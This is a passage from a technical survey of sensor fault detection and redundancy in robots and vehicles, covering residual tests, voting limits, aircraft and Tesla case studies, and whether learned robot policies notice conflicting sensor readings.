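At 20 checks a second, a threshold of 2.7 standard deviations would raise about 500 false alarms an hour if the errors are independent. The five-centimetre threshold in the table is only 2.24 standard deviations of the gap between camera and joints, so it would raise about 1,800. For the residual between the joints and an exact prediction, the same five centimetres is five standard deviations, so the test would miss moderate encoder faults. Engineers therefore usually scale each residual by its own noise before testing it.

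Persistence tests raise an alarm only when a discrepancy lasts, because most faults outlast most noise. If the alarm requires three consecutive checks above 2.7 standard deviations, independent noise sets it off about once in 42 hours. False alarms are more frequent when errors last from one check to the next. Requiring consecutive crossings also delays detection. A real six-centimetre offset crosses the threshold on about half of all checks, so three in a row take 14 checks on average, or 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for a single crossing.

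A cumulative sum can pick up offsets too small to cross the threshold reliably. Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, mentions this test, which dates from 1954, as an improvement on a plain threshold. One version updates a running score S at every check:

S ← max(0, S + |r|/σ − c).

With c = 1.5, the score of a healthy sensor keeps returning to zero, because |r|/σ averages 0.8. A lasting offset of two standard deviations adds about 0.5 to the score per check, so an alarm set at S = 10 goes off after about 20 checks, or roughly one second.

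These calculations require knowing how the residual behaves when nothing is wrong. The usual way to learn this, according to *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019), is to record the residual over a long period of contact-free motion. Baioumy and colleagues chose a threshold that keeps the false-alarm probability at or below a set limit whatever the noise distribution. Such a threshold can be much higher than necessary. For a residual with two components and a limit of 1 percent, the standard form of the underlying inequality gives a threshold of about 14 standard deviations, whereas three would be enough for normally distributed noise.

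### Results on robot arms

Of the robot-arm studies discussed here, the one by Baioumy and colleagues is closest to the gripper example. They simulated a two-joint arm with encoders, velocity sensors and a camera, and froze the first joint's encoder during a movement. The controller detected the fault, stopped using the encoders' position readings and recovered within 60 milliseconds. The first joint finished 0.15 degrees from its target, compared with 9.6 degrees when the controller kept using the frozen encoder. In another run, the controller also detected a four-centimetre shift of the camera, which was four times the standard deviation of the camera's noise.

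The controller's main estimate blends all the sensors, so one bad reading pulls it away from the truth and makes every sensor appear wrong. Isolating the fault therefore required two extra estimators, one using only the encoders and velocity sensors and the other using only the camera. The prediction simply assumed that each joint keeps its current speed, so it needed no masses or friction values. The test covered two faults on one arm and used no physical hardware.

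Many other studies use a residual based on momentum, which *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation* (2025) attributes to a 2003 paper by De Luca and Mattone. If M is the arm's inertia and q̇ its joint speeds, its momentum is p = M q̇, and the residual is

r = K [p − p₀ − ∫ (τ − n + r) dt].

Here p₀ is the starting momentum, τ the motor torque, n the modelled effect of gravity and other known forces, and K a gain. When something the model leaves out acts on the arm, r follows the unexplained torque with a short lag. The formula doesn't need acceleration measurements, which are usually noisy.

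*Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (Garcia, Salguero and colleagues, 2026) compared this residual with three others on a simulated six-joint arm. Each ten-second run was healthy or had one fault in the second joint: a weakened motor, extra friction or vibration. A neural network classified each run from the residuals. The table gives averages over five trainings and 3,000 test runs.

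| Residual | Correct class (%) | Faults missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 97.2 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Power at each joint | 84.7 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Total energy | 84.6 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Torque | 81.7 | 16.2 | 5.3 |

These results show how much the method depends on accurate sensors, but because the faults were mechanical, they don't show how well it would detect a faulty sensor. When Garcia and colleagues added position noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, the rate at which the momentum version recognised a weakened motor fell from 98 to 44 percent, mostly because the network labelled the fault as friction. Velocity noise of 1 percent of typical joint speed made the network miss 95 percent of all faults. The network had not been trained on this added noise, so retraining might help. Position noise didn't change the results for the power residual, which doesn't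 use measured position, but even the weakest velocity noise caused false alarms on almost every healthy run.

Garcia and colleagues also stress that feedback can hide a fault. If an encoder reads six centimetres too far, for example, the controller moves the gripper until the reading matches the target. The controller's measured error is then zero, but the gripper is six centimetres short of the target. A useful residual must therefore compare the encoder's reading with something other than the target.

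### Residuals learned from data

Writing a good physical model takes time, and data can replace part of the model. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) describes how engineers who don't know a system's equations can fit a parity relation to recordings of fault-free operation. A neural network can also learn to predict a reading, and its prediction error then serves as the residual.

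Jung tried this on two simulated water tanks with four sensors, aiming to locate faults using only fault-free training data. Jung built seven small networks, each of which received only the signals that one part of the physical description linked together. A single network that received every signal might have reacted to a leak without indicating where it was. When tank one leaked, the residuals from two of the seven networks changed clearly. The equations shared by those two residuals left two possible fault locations, the water level in tank one and the sensor that measures the tank's outflow.

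This correctly narrowed the list of possible faults but left more than one. Another residual barely moved, though it should have responded to the leak, and Jung suggests that the residual's network wasn't accurate enough. When the second tank's outlet clogged, one residual jumped and then returned to normal, so any test that used only its later values would have given the wrong result.

*Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* (2025) demonstrates fault detection on a robot arm using a network's prediction errors. The total error revealed faults, and the errors at individual joints identified the right joint for a minor fault but the wrong one for a major fault. Perhaps the major fault also distorted the network's predictions for the healthy joints, much as one bad sensor distorts an estimate that combines several.

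### Model error, contact, drift and shared signatures

Every model is a little wrong, so a healthy robot's residuals are never exactly zero. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) accounts for this at a large X-ray laser by statistically testing whether the residual has departed from its normal behaviour. Wider thresholds also help but miss small faults, and fitting residuals to data helps but requires representative recordings. Garcia and colleagues included model error by making their simulated arm 5 percent heavier than the nominal model, with 3 to 15 percent more friction. But the mismatch was identical in training and testing, so the network could learn it as normal. A robot whose parts wear or whose load changes would be a harder test.

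Contact is a more serious problem for robots that handle things. If the gripper hits a box that isn't in the model, the commands no longer produce the predicted motion, even though every sensor works. In the gripper's table, the camera and joints agree with each other but not with the prediction, just as they do when a joint slips. Contact doesn't affect the residual between camera and joints, because that residual depends on the arm's geometry, not on the forces acting on it. A robot that only needs to check its sensors can therefore rely on this residual during contact, but without the prediction it can't identify which sensor is faulty.

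More measurements can restore some of the lost information. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) explains that a force sensor at the hand measures expected contact there, so software can distinguish it from an unexpected blow to the arm. According to *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018), a collision affects the momentum residuals of the joints between the base and the point of impact, which indicates the segment that was hit. Locating the exact point requires more measurements. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-joint limb that moves in a plane, where a contact has three unknowns (two force components and a position) but the joints supply only two torques. A force sensor at the base provides the missing measurement.

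An observer can miss slow drift entirely. If the camera's reading drifts by one millimetre per second, the observer with L = 0.1 follows it, and the residual levels off at half a millimetre, far below the noise. But the gap between the camera and a healthy set of joint sensors keeps growing, and passes five centimetres after 50 seconds. A cumulative sum would raise the alarm sooner. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) derives conditions under which a residual equals the size of a constant offset or a steady drift. Where such a residual exists, it doesn't fade while the offset lasts, so the controller could subtract the error instead of discarding the sensor.

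Some faults have the same signature because they affect the model's equations in the same place. van Esch, Ghanipoor and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Model-Data Fault Diagnosis for Wafer Handler Robots*, studied this problem in a simulated robot that carries silicon wafers. A broken belt and a slight tilt of the arm enter the same equations, so no residual can respond to one and ignore the other. The faults develop differently over time, however, so the researchers estimated the disturbance each caused and trained a classifier on that signal. It was right 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.7 percent for a classifier trained on the raw commands and readings. The test tilts, of 1.8 and 4.5 degrees, were close to the 2 and 5 degrees used in training, so the 98.6 percent figure may overstate the method's accuracy on other tilts.

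*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) distinguishes faults by the directions in which they push the readings and their rates of change. Two faults can be told apart if these directions differ enough, but a little noise is enough to confuse them when the directions nearly coincide. van Esch and colleagues found that tilts of about a thousandth of a radian were indistinguishable from the estimator's ordinary error, and they recommend adding a sensor for vertical motion, which tilt affects more directly.

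## How many sensors it takes, and when a vote goes wrong

A robot with three estimates of the same distance can often work out which one is wrong, as in the gripper example, where one estimate came from a model. Engineers who don't want to rely on a model can instead install several copies of one sensor, which is called hardware redundancy. The copies protect against some failures much better than others.

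### Two sensors, three sensors and a vote

A single sensor that gives a false but plausible distance shows no sign of the error. A second sensor measuring the same distance exposes the error because the two readings differ, but the difference doesn't show which sensor has failed. Detecting the error is enough for a machine that can safely stop, such as a table-top arm that can hold still until someone inspects it. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its computers must determine which reading to keep using.

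With three sensors, a computer can take a majority vote. If one fails, the other two agree and outvote it. Noisy readings rarely match exactly, so a common method is to take the middle value. For readings of 0.40, 0.405 and 0.46 metres, the middle value is 0.405. If the third sensor jumps to 0.86 metres, the middle value stays at 0.405, while the average rises from 0.42 to 0.555 metres.

Voting helps a great deal when sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a job. The chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. That is over 300 times lower than the chance that any given sensor fails.

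### The general rule for linear systems

Most robots carry few exact copies of a sensor, and many of their sensors measure only part of what the controller needs to know. Control theorists have a rule for how much redundancy is enough in such cases. It covers linear systems without noise:

x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t) + a(t).

Here x is the state, such as the gripper's position and speed, and y lists the readings of p sensors. The term a(t) contains each sensor's error, which is zero if the sensor is healthy and can be anything if it is corrupted. The equations leave out the motor commands, since the computer can already account for their effect.

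Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, call a system k-sparse observable if its state can still be recovered after removing any k sensors. When any k sensors may be corrupted, the state can be estimated exactly if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable.

The factor of two comes from an argument that Mishra and colleagues borrow from error-correcting codes. Let θ be the largest number of sensors that can be removed, whichever ones they are, without losing the ability to tell any two starting states apart. Two different starting states can then give the same full sequence of readings at no more than p − θ − 1 healthy sensors, so the sequences must differ at θ + 1 sensors or more.

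Errors in θ or fewer sensors can't turn one valid set of readings into another, so the computer can always detect them. Correcting them is harder. The computer has to choose the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors, and this choice is certain to be right only if the errors cover less than half the distance to any other state:

detection: k ≤ θ;  correction: k < (θ + 1)/2, or equivalently 2k ≤ θ.

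Mishra and colleagues illustrate the limit with five sensors and θ = 3. Two possible states give the same readings at sensor 1 and different readings at the other four. If the readings from sensors 2 and 3 fit one state and those from sensors 4 and 5 fit the other, either pair could be corrupted, and no calculation on these readings can determine which.

For three sensors that each measure the gripper's distance directly, any one is enough on its own, so θ is 2. They can expose two false readings but correct only one. If the true distance is 0.40 metres and two sensors both show 0.46, the disagreement reveals a problem, but a majority vote picks 0.46. The same formulas give the limits for other numbers of direct sensors:

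| Direct sensors | False readings they can always detect | False readings they can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |

A fourth sensor improves detection but not correction, because four sensors can split two against two. Correction is guaranteed only when a minority of the sensors are corrupted.

### When the sensors measure different things

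Counting sensors can be misleading if some of them measure only part of the state. Suppose the gripper moves at a steady but unknown speed. The camera and the joint sensors measure its position, and a third sensor measures its speed. Removing any one sensor leaves at least one that measures position, and two position readings at different times also give the speed. But removing both the camera and the joint sensors leaves only the speed, which isn't enough to work out where the gripper is. So θ is 1, and these three sensors can always detect one fault but can't be relied on to correct any.

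If the camera reads six centimetres too far throughout the movement, it disagrees with the joint sensors. Both position readings still change at the rate the speed sensor measures, so the speed sensor can't show which one is right. If the camera had frozen instead, the speed sensor would have shown that the camera was wrong, because an unchanging position doesn't fit a moving gripper. Some faults can therefore be corrected even where the rule doesn't guarantee it. In the earlier example, the prediction from motor commands could identify the camera as the faulty sensor because the prediction started from a known position, which made it as useful as another position sensor.

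That prediction also relied on the motors obeying their commands. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the rule to cases where up to s sensors and up to r motors or other inputs may be corrupted. The sensors left after removing any 2s must still determine the state, even if any 2r inputs are unknown. Three direct position sensors meet this condition for one corrupted sensor, because each measures the gripper's position regardless of what the motors did. If one of the three estimates in the vote comes from the motor commands instead, the condition fails, and a slipping joint can look like a camera fault.

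### Voting with noise

A simple vote can't distinguish noise from a small fault. Mishra and colleagues start with three noisy sensors, at most one of them corrupted, that measure the same slowly changing number. For each pair, the computer runs a Kalman filter, an observer that uses the known noise levels to set how strongly it corrects its estimate. The computer then tests whether both sensors' readings fit that estimate over a long window, and uses a pair that passes.

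The chosen pair may still include the corrupted sensor. But if the window is long enough, any errors that sensor adds will almost certainly be too small to make the estimate noticeably worse than one from the least accurate pair of healthy sensors. Mishra and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better result, because a corrupted sensor might supply no useful information.

One simulation added random errors to two of five sensors. Of the ten possible groups of three, only the group without corrupted sensors passed the test. With 15 sensors, five of them corrupted, there are 3,003 possible groups of ten. A logic solver that uses each failed group to rule out others made the search about ten times faster at that size.

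These guarantees also depend on a correct model and a known limit on how many sensors can be corrupted. The arm's geometry is nonlinear because the hand's position depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles. Mishra and colleagues note that the same counting rule holds for nonlinear systems without noise, provided that "recoverable after removing sensors" is defined correspondingly for those systems. Their results for noisy sensors cover only linear systems.

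### False readings that fit a possible motion

Some false readings can't be detected however many sensors a robot has. If the full set of readings matches what healthy sensors would have shown during some other possible motion, it satisfies every consistency relation, and every residual is as small as it would be on a healthy robot. A detector that uses only the readings can't distinguish the two cases, so if it raised an alarm over the false readings, it would also raise one whenever the other motion really happened.

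This limit comes from the information in the readings, so it applies to neural networks as well as hand-written tests. A larger network or a longer history of the same false readings wouldn't help. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues cite work by Pasqualetti and colleagues that links undetectable attacks to a system's zero dynamics, internal motions that leave the measured outputs at zero.

Whether a motion looks possible depends on what other information the detector has. Three position sensors that all read six centimetres too far still agree with each other. The detector may be able to rule out the position they report if it also has the gripper's starting position and the commands the motors have carried out since. That information has to come from somewhere other than the false readings, such as another sensor or a trusted record of the commands. Ordinary faults are unlikely to produce such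 closely matching errors unless something makes several sensors fail in the same way.

### Sensors that fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several sensors. Even a small share of such failures removes much of the benefit of voting. If three sensors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a job, and 5 percent of those failures affect all three at once, the chance of a shared failure is 50 in a million, compared with about three in a million for two or more separate failures. Voting then makes the system about 19 times less likely to fail than a single sensor, instead of over 300 times.

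Sensors on a robot can share a data link, a power supply, a clock or a calibration file. If a scene camera and a wrist camera use the same link and it stalls, both will keep indicating the gripper's position from before the stall. A vote among the two cameras and the joint sensors would then reject the joint sensors' correct reading.

Something similar happened on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320 that crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) describe the inquiry by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, where both worked. The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle becomes too large, so the A320's computers normally limit it.

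Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the fuselage with water without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the cruise. According to Albright (2016), a case study that reproduces long extracts from the BEA's final report, they stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal angles for cruising flight. At first, the blocked sensors therefore showed roughly the right value, as a frozen camera does while the arm is still. The aircraft's monitoring system gave no warning because the two sensors had stopped almost simultaneously and at nearly the same angle.

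About 40 minutes later the crew slowed the aircraft at roughly 3,000 feet to demonstrate the automatic limits, although the Airbus manual specifies 14,000 feet for such checks. The angle of attack rose as the aircraft slowed, but the two blocked sensors still showed a cruising angle, so the limits did not take effect while the crew waited for them. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, and investigators concluded from this that the third sensor was still working. The crew lost control, and the recordings end 62 seconds after the first warning.

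If the working sensor had read, say, 15 degrees, the middle of the three values would have been 4.2, so a vote would have chosen a blocked sensor. When two of three readings are false, a system can in principle detect the problem, but voting can't correct it. The BEA also cites as causes the improvised test at low altitude and a horizontal stabiliser that the automatic trim had moved fully nose-up as the aircraft slowed.

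A different check did catch the fault. The A320 calculated its weight in two ways, once using the angle of attack and once by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight. When the results diverged, the message "CHECK GW" (for gross weight) appeared on a cockpit display, but the crew didn't notice it. The check used analytical redundancy. The two calculations relied on different measurements, so the frozen water affected only the one that used the angle of attack.

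Shared causes don't always produce matching errors. Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, examined a flight on which blocked drain holes had trapped water in the probes that measure airspeed. All three systems gave false airspeeds, but at various times during the take-off and climb. The crew didn't detect the false readings, but the aircraft's computers did, and they disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust control and issued several alerts. One alert was an instruction to cross-check the three airspeeds, but it didn't initially fit on the screen. The aircraft landed safely.

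The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, a system that could automatically push the nose down, used only one of them on any given flight and didn't compare it with the other. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from the sensor in use led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the two crashes killed 346 people. A comparison couldn't have shown which sensor was faulty, but detecting the disagreement would have been enough to switch MCAS off, and pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors.

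### The argument for fewer kinds of sensor

Sensors that work on different principles share fewer causes of failure. Glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar, which is one reason many carmakers combine cameras with radar or LiDAR. Tesla, by contrast, stopped using radar in 2021 and removed its ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its driving system now relies on cameras.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended this choice on safety grounds. 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article from a Chinese motoring account, paraphrases the argument: conflicting data confuse the system, and this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

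1. Different kinds of sensor will sometimes disagree about the road ahead.
2. When they do, the car has no reliable way to tell which is right.
3. The resulting mistakes cause more harm than the extra sensors prevent.
4. A car with only cameras avoids these conflicts and can see well enough to drive safely.

The evidence for disagreement is strong, as Cao and colleagues' comparison of camera and LiDAR detections showed.

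A car can't tell which of two conflicting sensors is right if both are equally trusted and it has no other information, but it usually has more to go on. Each sensor's weaknesses are partly predictable. For example, LiDAR can have trouble with traffic cones, and cameras with glare. Successive readings as the car moves can also confirm or rule out an object. Sometimes the car can safely slow down without knowing which sensor is right, but frequent braking for nonexistent obstacles is hazardous, particularly with traffic close behind.

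Extra sensors can prevent harm, but their conflicts can also cause it, and which effect is larger depends on how the software combines the readings. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and installed it in some Model S and Model X cars, then dropped it on the grounds that radar lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio. In theory, adding a sensor shouldn't do this, because a correctly weighted average is more precise than either reading alone. But the result can be worse if the software misjudges the noise or merges readings of different things, such as a radar echo from an overhead bridge and a camera image of the road beneath it.

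Merging inputs without checking them also caused the damage in Lee and colleagues' experiments with sound and images. Musk's argument is therefore strongest against systems that merge sensors this way and weaker against systems that check them first, though checking adds complexity and can itself fail.

Relying on cameras alone removes the disagreement with radar but not the camera's error. If glare hides a stopped lorry, a radar that detects it will contradict the camera, but without radar the car may get no indication that anything is there. The car then has to detect the problem from the images themselves, for instance by noticing that they look washed out. Several cameras provide some redundancy, but fog or low sun can affect more than one of them at once.

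Carmakers that use several sensor types make a similar point. 试驾备忘录 reports that most large Chinese manufacturers treat LiDAR as a safety backup, and that falling prices have brought it to cars costing around 100,000 yuan. An expert at a leading LiDAR maker, which has a commercial interest in the question, argues that unusual road conditions are rare for the industry as a whole but certain for the driver who meets them. Their rarity still matters when the extra sensor also causes mistakes in ordinary traffic, which is the trade-off Musk's argument is about.

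Musk may not have held the strongest form of the argument. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site Electrek, says that Musk acknowledged in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. On that view, the objection is to poor radar, and conflict between sensors is acceptable if the second sensor is good enough. The report also says that Musk overruled Tesla engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

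### The US investigation into Tesla's cameras

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how well Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects that its view is impaired. The agency began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that stage on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. The agency then opened a fuller engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this stage typically comes before a recall.

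When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to recognise when the cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software a degradation detection system. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records include other crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA says the data "raise concerns" but has not concluded that the system is defective.

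Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. The true number of crashes may be higher, because NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

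These crashes suggest that a camera-only car can fail to notice that it can't see, which is relevant to the claim that cameras alone are good enough. They don't show that radar would have prevented the crashes. Nine crashes also can't show whether cars with more kinds of sensor are safer overall. That would require comparing crash rates per mile in similar conditions.

In a letter dated 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA asked Tesla what role each sensor had played in FSD since 2020 and which poor-visibility conditions the system can't recognise. It also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

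Several of NHTSA's questions concern the balance between missed faults and false alarms. The agency asked for the detection software's thresholds, its counts of correct and incorrect alerts, and details of any changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A correct detection helps only if the driver notices the alert, and the crew of flight 888T didn't notice theirs.

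Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". On 5 December, 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as ongoing.

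## What noticing would mean for a learned policy, and whether training rewards it

Engineers designed the weight check that could have warned the crew of flight 888T. A standard vision-language-action policy has no comparison like this built in, so if it makes one, it learned to do so during training. Testing for this requires a precise definition of "noticing" a frozen camera, because the word can mean several things. A robot's network can contain a clear sign of the fault even when the robot crashes, and a robot can also finish its task without any such sign in its network.

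### Six meanings of noticing

The table separates six meanings, using the arm whose scene camera froze while it moved towards a bowl.

| Meaning | With the frozen camera | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | The arm puts the bowl on the plate anyway | Compare success rates with and without the false reading |
| Reaction | The arm moves differently because the picture and the joint angles conflict | Mix readings from two situations and look for behaviour that a fixed blend can't explain |
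| Encoding | Numbers inside the network differ between conflicting and consistent inputs | Train a simple classifier on those numbers and try it on new tasks |
| Alarm | A warning goes to an operator or another program | Count missed conflicts and false alarms |
| Isolation | The warning names the scene camera | Falsify each sensor in turn and check that the answer changes to match |
| Safe response | The arm stops, slows down or uses its good sensors without doing harm | Measure collisions, forces and dropped objects as well as success |

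Reaction needs the most careful test. Changing any input that a policy uses will change its motion, whether or not the inputs conflict. Suppose the gripper is 40 centimetres from the base in situation A and 46 centimetres in situation B. An experimenter can give the policy joint angles and a picture from the same situation, or take the joint angles from one and the picture from the other. If m(A,B) is the motion with joints from A and the picture from B, the effect of the conflict is

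D = m(A,B) + m(B,A) − m(A,A) − m(B,B).

A policy that always uses 0.8 times the joint reading plus 0.2 times the camera reading will place the gripper at 41.2 and 44.8 centimetres for the mixed inputs. These add up to 86, the same as 40 and 46, so D is zero even though both sensors affect the motion. If a policy instead halves its speed whenever the readings disagree, D is clearly negative when m is speed. Neural networks are usually more complicated than a fixed weighted average, so D will rarely be exactly zero even when a network doesn't react to conflict. Convincing evidence would therefore need a similar effect across many pairs of situations.

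A classifier may detect the conflict in the network's internal activations even if those activations have no effect on the motion. The policies described earlier have no output for an alarm, so raising one would require an added output or a separate monitor. The number of sensors still limits fault isolation, so no network could reliably identify the faulty sensor from a single picture and one set of joint angles.

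A policy can complete its task despite a sensor fault and still act unsafely. When Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera on a real arm, π0.5 completed the task in nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine the robot touched something other than the target.

### Two policies that pass the wrong test

A policy that receives joint data but ignores it would move the same way if those readings had noise, a constant offset, a slow drift or a disconnected cable. It would pass every test of tolerance to joint noise, but it could never detect a conflict between the joints and the camera. OpenVLA would also pass, because it has no joint input.

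The perfect score could also mislead engineers about a real encoder fault. The servo loop still uses the encoders, so a false angle would send the arm to the wrong place until the policy corrected it from the picture. A joint-noise test is informative only with separate evidence that the policy uses its joint data, such as a drop in success when that data is missing.

A policy that stops the arm whenever a picture looks unlike its training data would stop for a black image, but also for a new tablecloth or an unfamiliar shadow. Suppose one job in 200 has a camera fault that changes the picture's appearance, and the policy stops in 95 percent of those jobs and 20 percent of healthy ones. Only about one stop in 43 would then involve a camera fault, and operators would soon restart the arm without checking.

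This policy would also miss the frozen camera, because the old picture looks normal. A fair test of an alarm should therefore include both accurate pictures that look strange and false pictures that look normal.

### The argument that training does not reward noticing

One argument for expecting ordinary policies not to notice conflicts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Robot demonstrations contain almost only readings that agree with one another.
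2. The imitation loss rewards the right action, and a policy can produce the right action without comparing its sensors.
3. A policy can lower its loss by relying on one sensor.
4. So nothing in training favours noticing.

Even if the argument about what training rewards is sound, a network might still acquire a signal of sensor conflict as a by-product of learning something else.

The gripper example shows how the first two premises work together. Suppose a policy must reach a bowl 60 centimetres from the base, and it estimates the gripper's position as w times the joint reading plus 1 − w times the camera reading. If both readings are exactly right, every value of w gives the correct movement and zero loss, so training doesn't favour any value or reward computing the difference between the readings. With the ordinary noise assumed earlier, the best value of w is 0.8, which gives the fixed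 average that hides a conflict.

### Contradictions in pretraining

The first premise is plausible for robot data. People usually record demonstrations on working robots and would probably consider a session with a frozen camera spoiled. But a VLA policy starts from a network already trained on images and text, some of which surely contain mismatches. Perhaps an ability to recognise them carries over to the robot.

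Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025), in *CLASH*, tested for this ability in models that answer questions about images. They paired photographs with captions that were wrong in one detail, such as "cat" for "dog", and asked about that detail. One of the four possible answers was that the information conflicted. GPT-5 chose that answer in 87 percent of the 1,289 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88 percent. Most of the open models did far worse. Qwen2.5-VL chose it in 8 percent of cases and LLaVA-1.5 in almost none.

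The difficulty seems to lie in comparing different kinds of input. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that models from 2024 recognised about 90 percent of conflicts within one kind of input, but as few as 3 percent when the evidence was split between kinds. They traced this to attention, which gave much more weight to text than to images. More training data of each kind separately didn't correct the imbalance, but putting both kinds in the same training example reduced it. *CAER* (2026) similarly concludes that models can extract the relevant facts from an image but often fail to recognise when a conflicting text is wrong.

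The pretraining objection is therefore somewhat persuasive for the largest models, but less so for robot policies. π0's backbone has only three billion parameters, and the small open models in these tests mostly did badly. Image and text pretraining also doesn't include joint angles, as Zhao and colleagues point out. And choosing "conflicting information" from a list is easier than detecting a conflict unprompted while producing motion.

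After Popordanoska and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on contradictory examples, its score rose from near zero to 77 percent. This suggests that the model had failed to detect contradictions because its earlier training hadn't taught it to, rather than because of its design.

### Deliberately corrupted readings

Engineers can corrupt robot data in the same way, by replacing some sensor readings with false ones and keeping the correct actions. Comparing the sensors can then lead to better actions, so training can reward comparison even though the imitation loss still has no term for it.

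Suppose that in 1 percent of training examples the camera reading is unrelated to the gripper's true position and falls anywhere within a one-metre range. A policy trained with squared error does best by outputting the average correct action given its readings. As in the earlier causal-inference example, which used the same figures, the best policy should give the camera much less weight when the two readings are far apart. A fixed blend of the readings can't do this, so the best possible network must in effect estimate how likely it is that both readings reflect the same gripper position.

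But the benefit is small. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated position under these assumptions, with the gripper in the middle of the one-metre range.

| Strategy | Typical error (cm) |
|---|---|
| Keep the camera weight that suits healthy data, 0.2 | 1.06 |
| Ignore the camera | 1.00 |
| Always give the camera a weight of 0.075 | 0.96 |
| Compare the readings, then weight the camera accordingly | 0.90 |

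Most of the improvement comes from relying less on the camera all the time, which doesn't require comparing it with other sensors. Training on corrupted data can therefore produce a policy that tolerates false readings better but still can't distinguish them from true ones.

A real-robot experiment fits this pattern. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high, then changed the table's height. They trained one version with random errors of up to five centimetres in the hand's height reading. The results table gives successes out of 30.

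| Version of π0 | 72 cm table | 80 cm table | 90 cm table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal proprioception | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Proprioception with noise in training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| No proprioception | 30 | 30 | 17 |

All the sensors were accurate here. The normal version failed when the table moved because it had based its movements on the absolute height of the hand. Noise in training brought the results closer to those of the version without proprioception, which suggests that the policy learned to rely less on the height reading. The experiment didn't test whether the policy compared that reading with the picture.

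### Evidence that policies rely on one sensor

There is direct evidence for the third premise. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained some policies on images alone and others on images plus the gripper's position, orientation and opening. They report that the policies with both inputs performed 15.8 percent worse, even though the extra information was accurate. Average success across eight simulated tasks was 72.6 percent with images alone and 62.8 percent with both. Octo, an open-source VLA policy, also did worse with both inputs, averaging 73 percent on four tasks compared with 83 percent with images alone.

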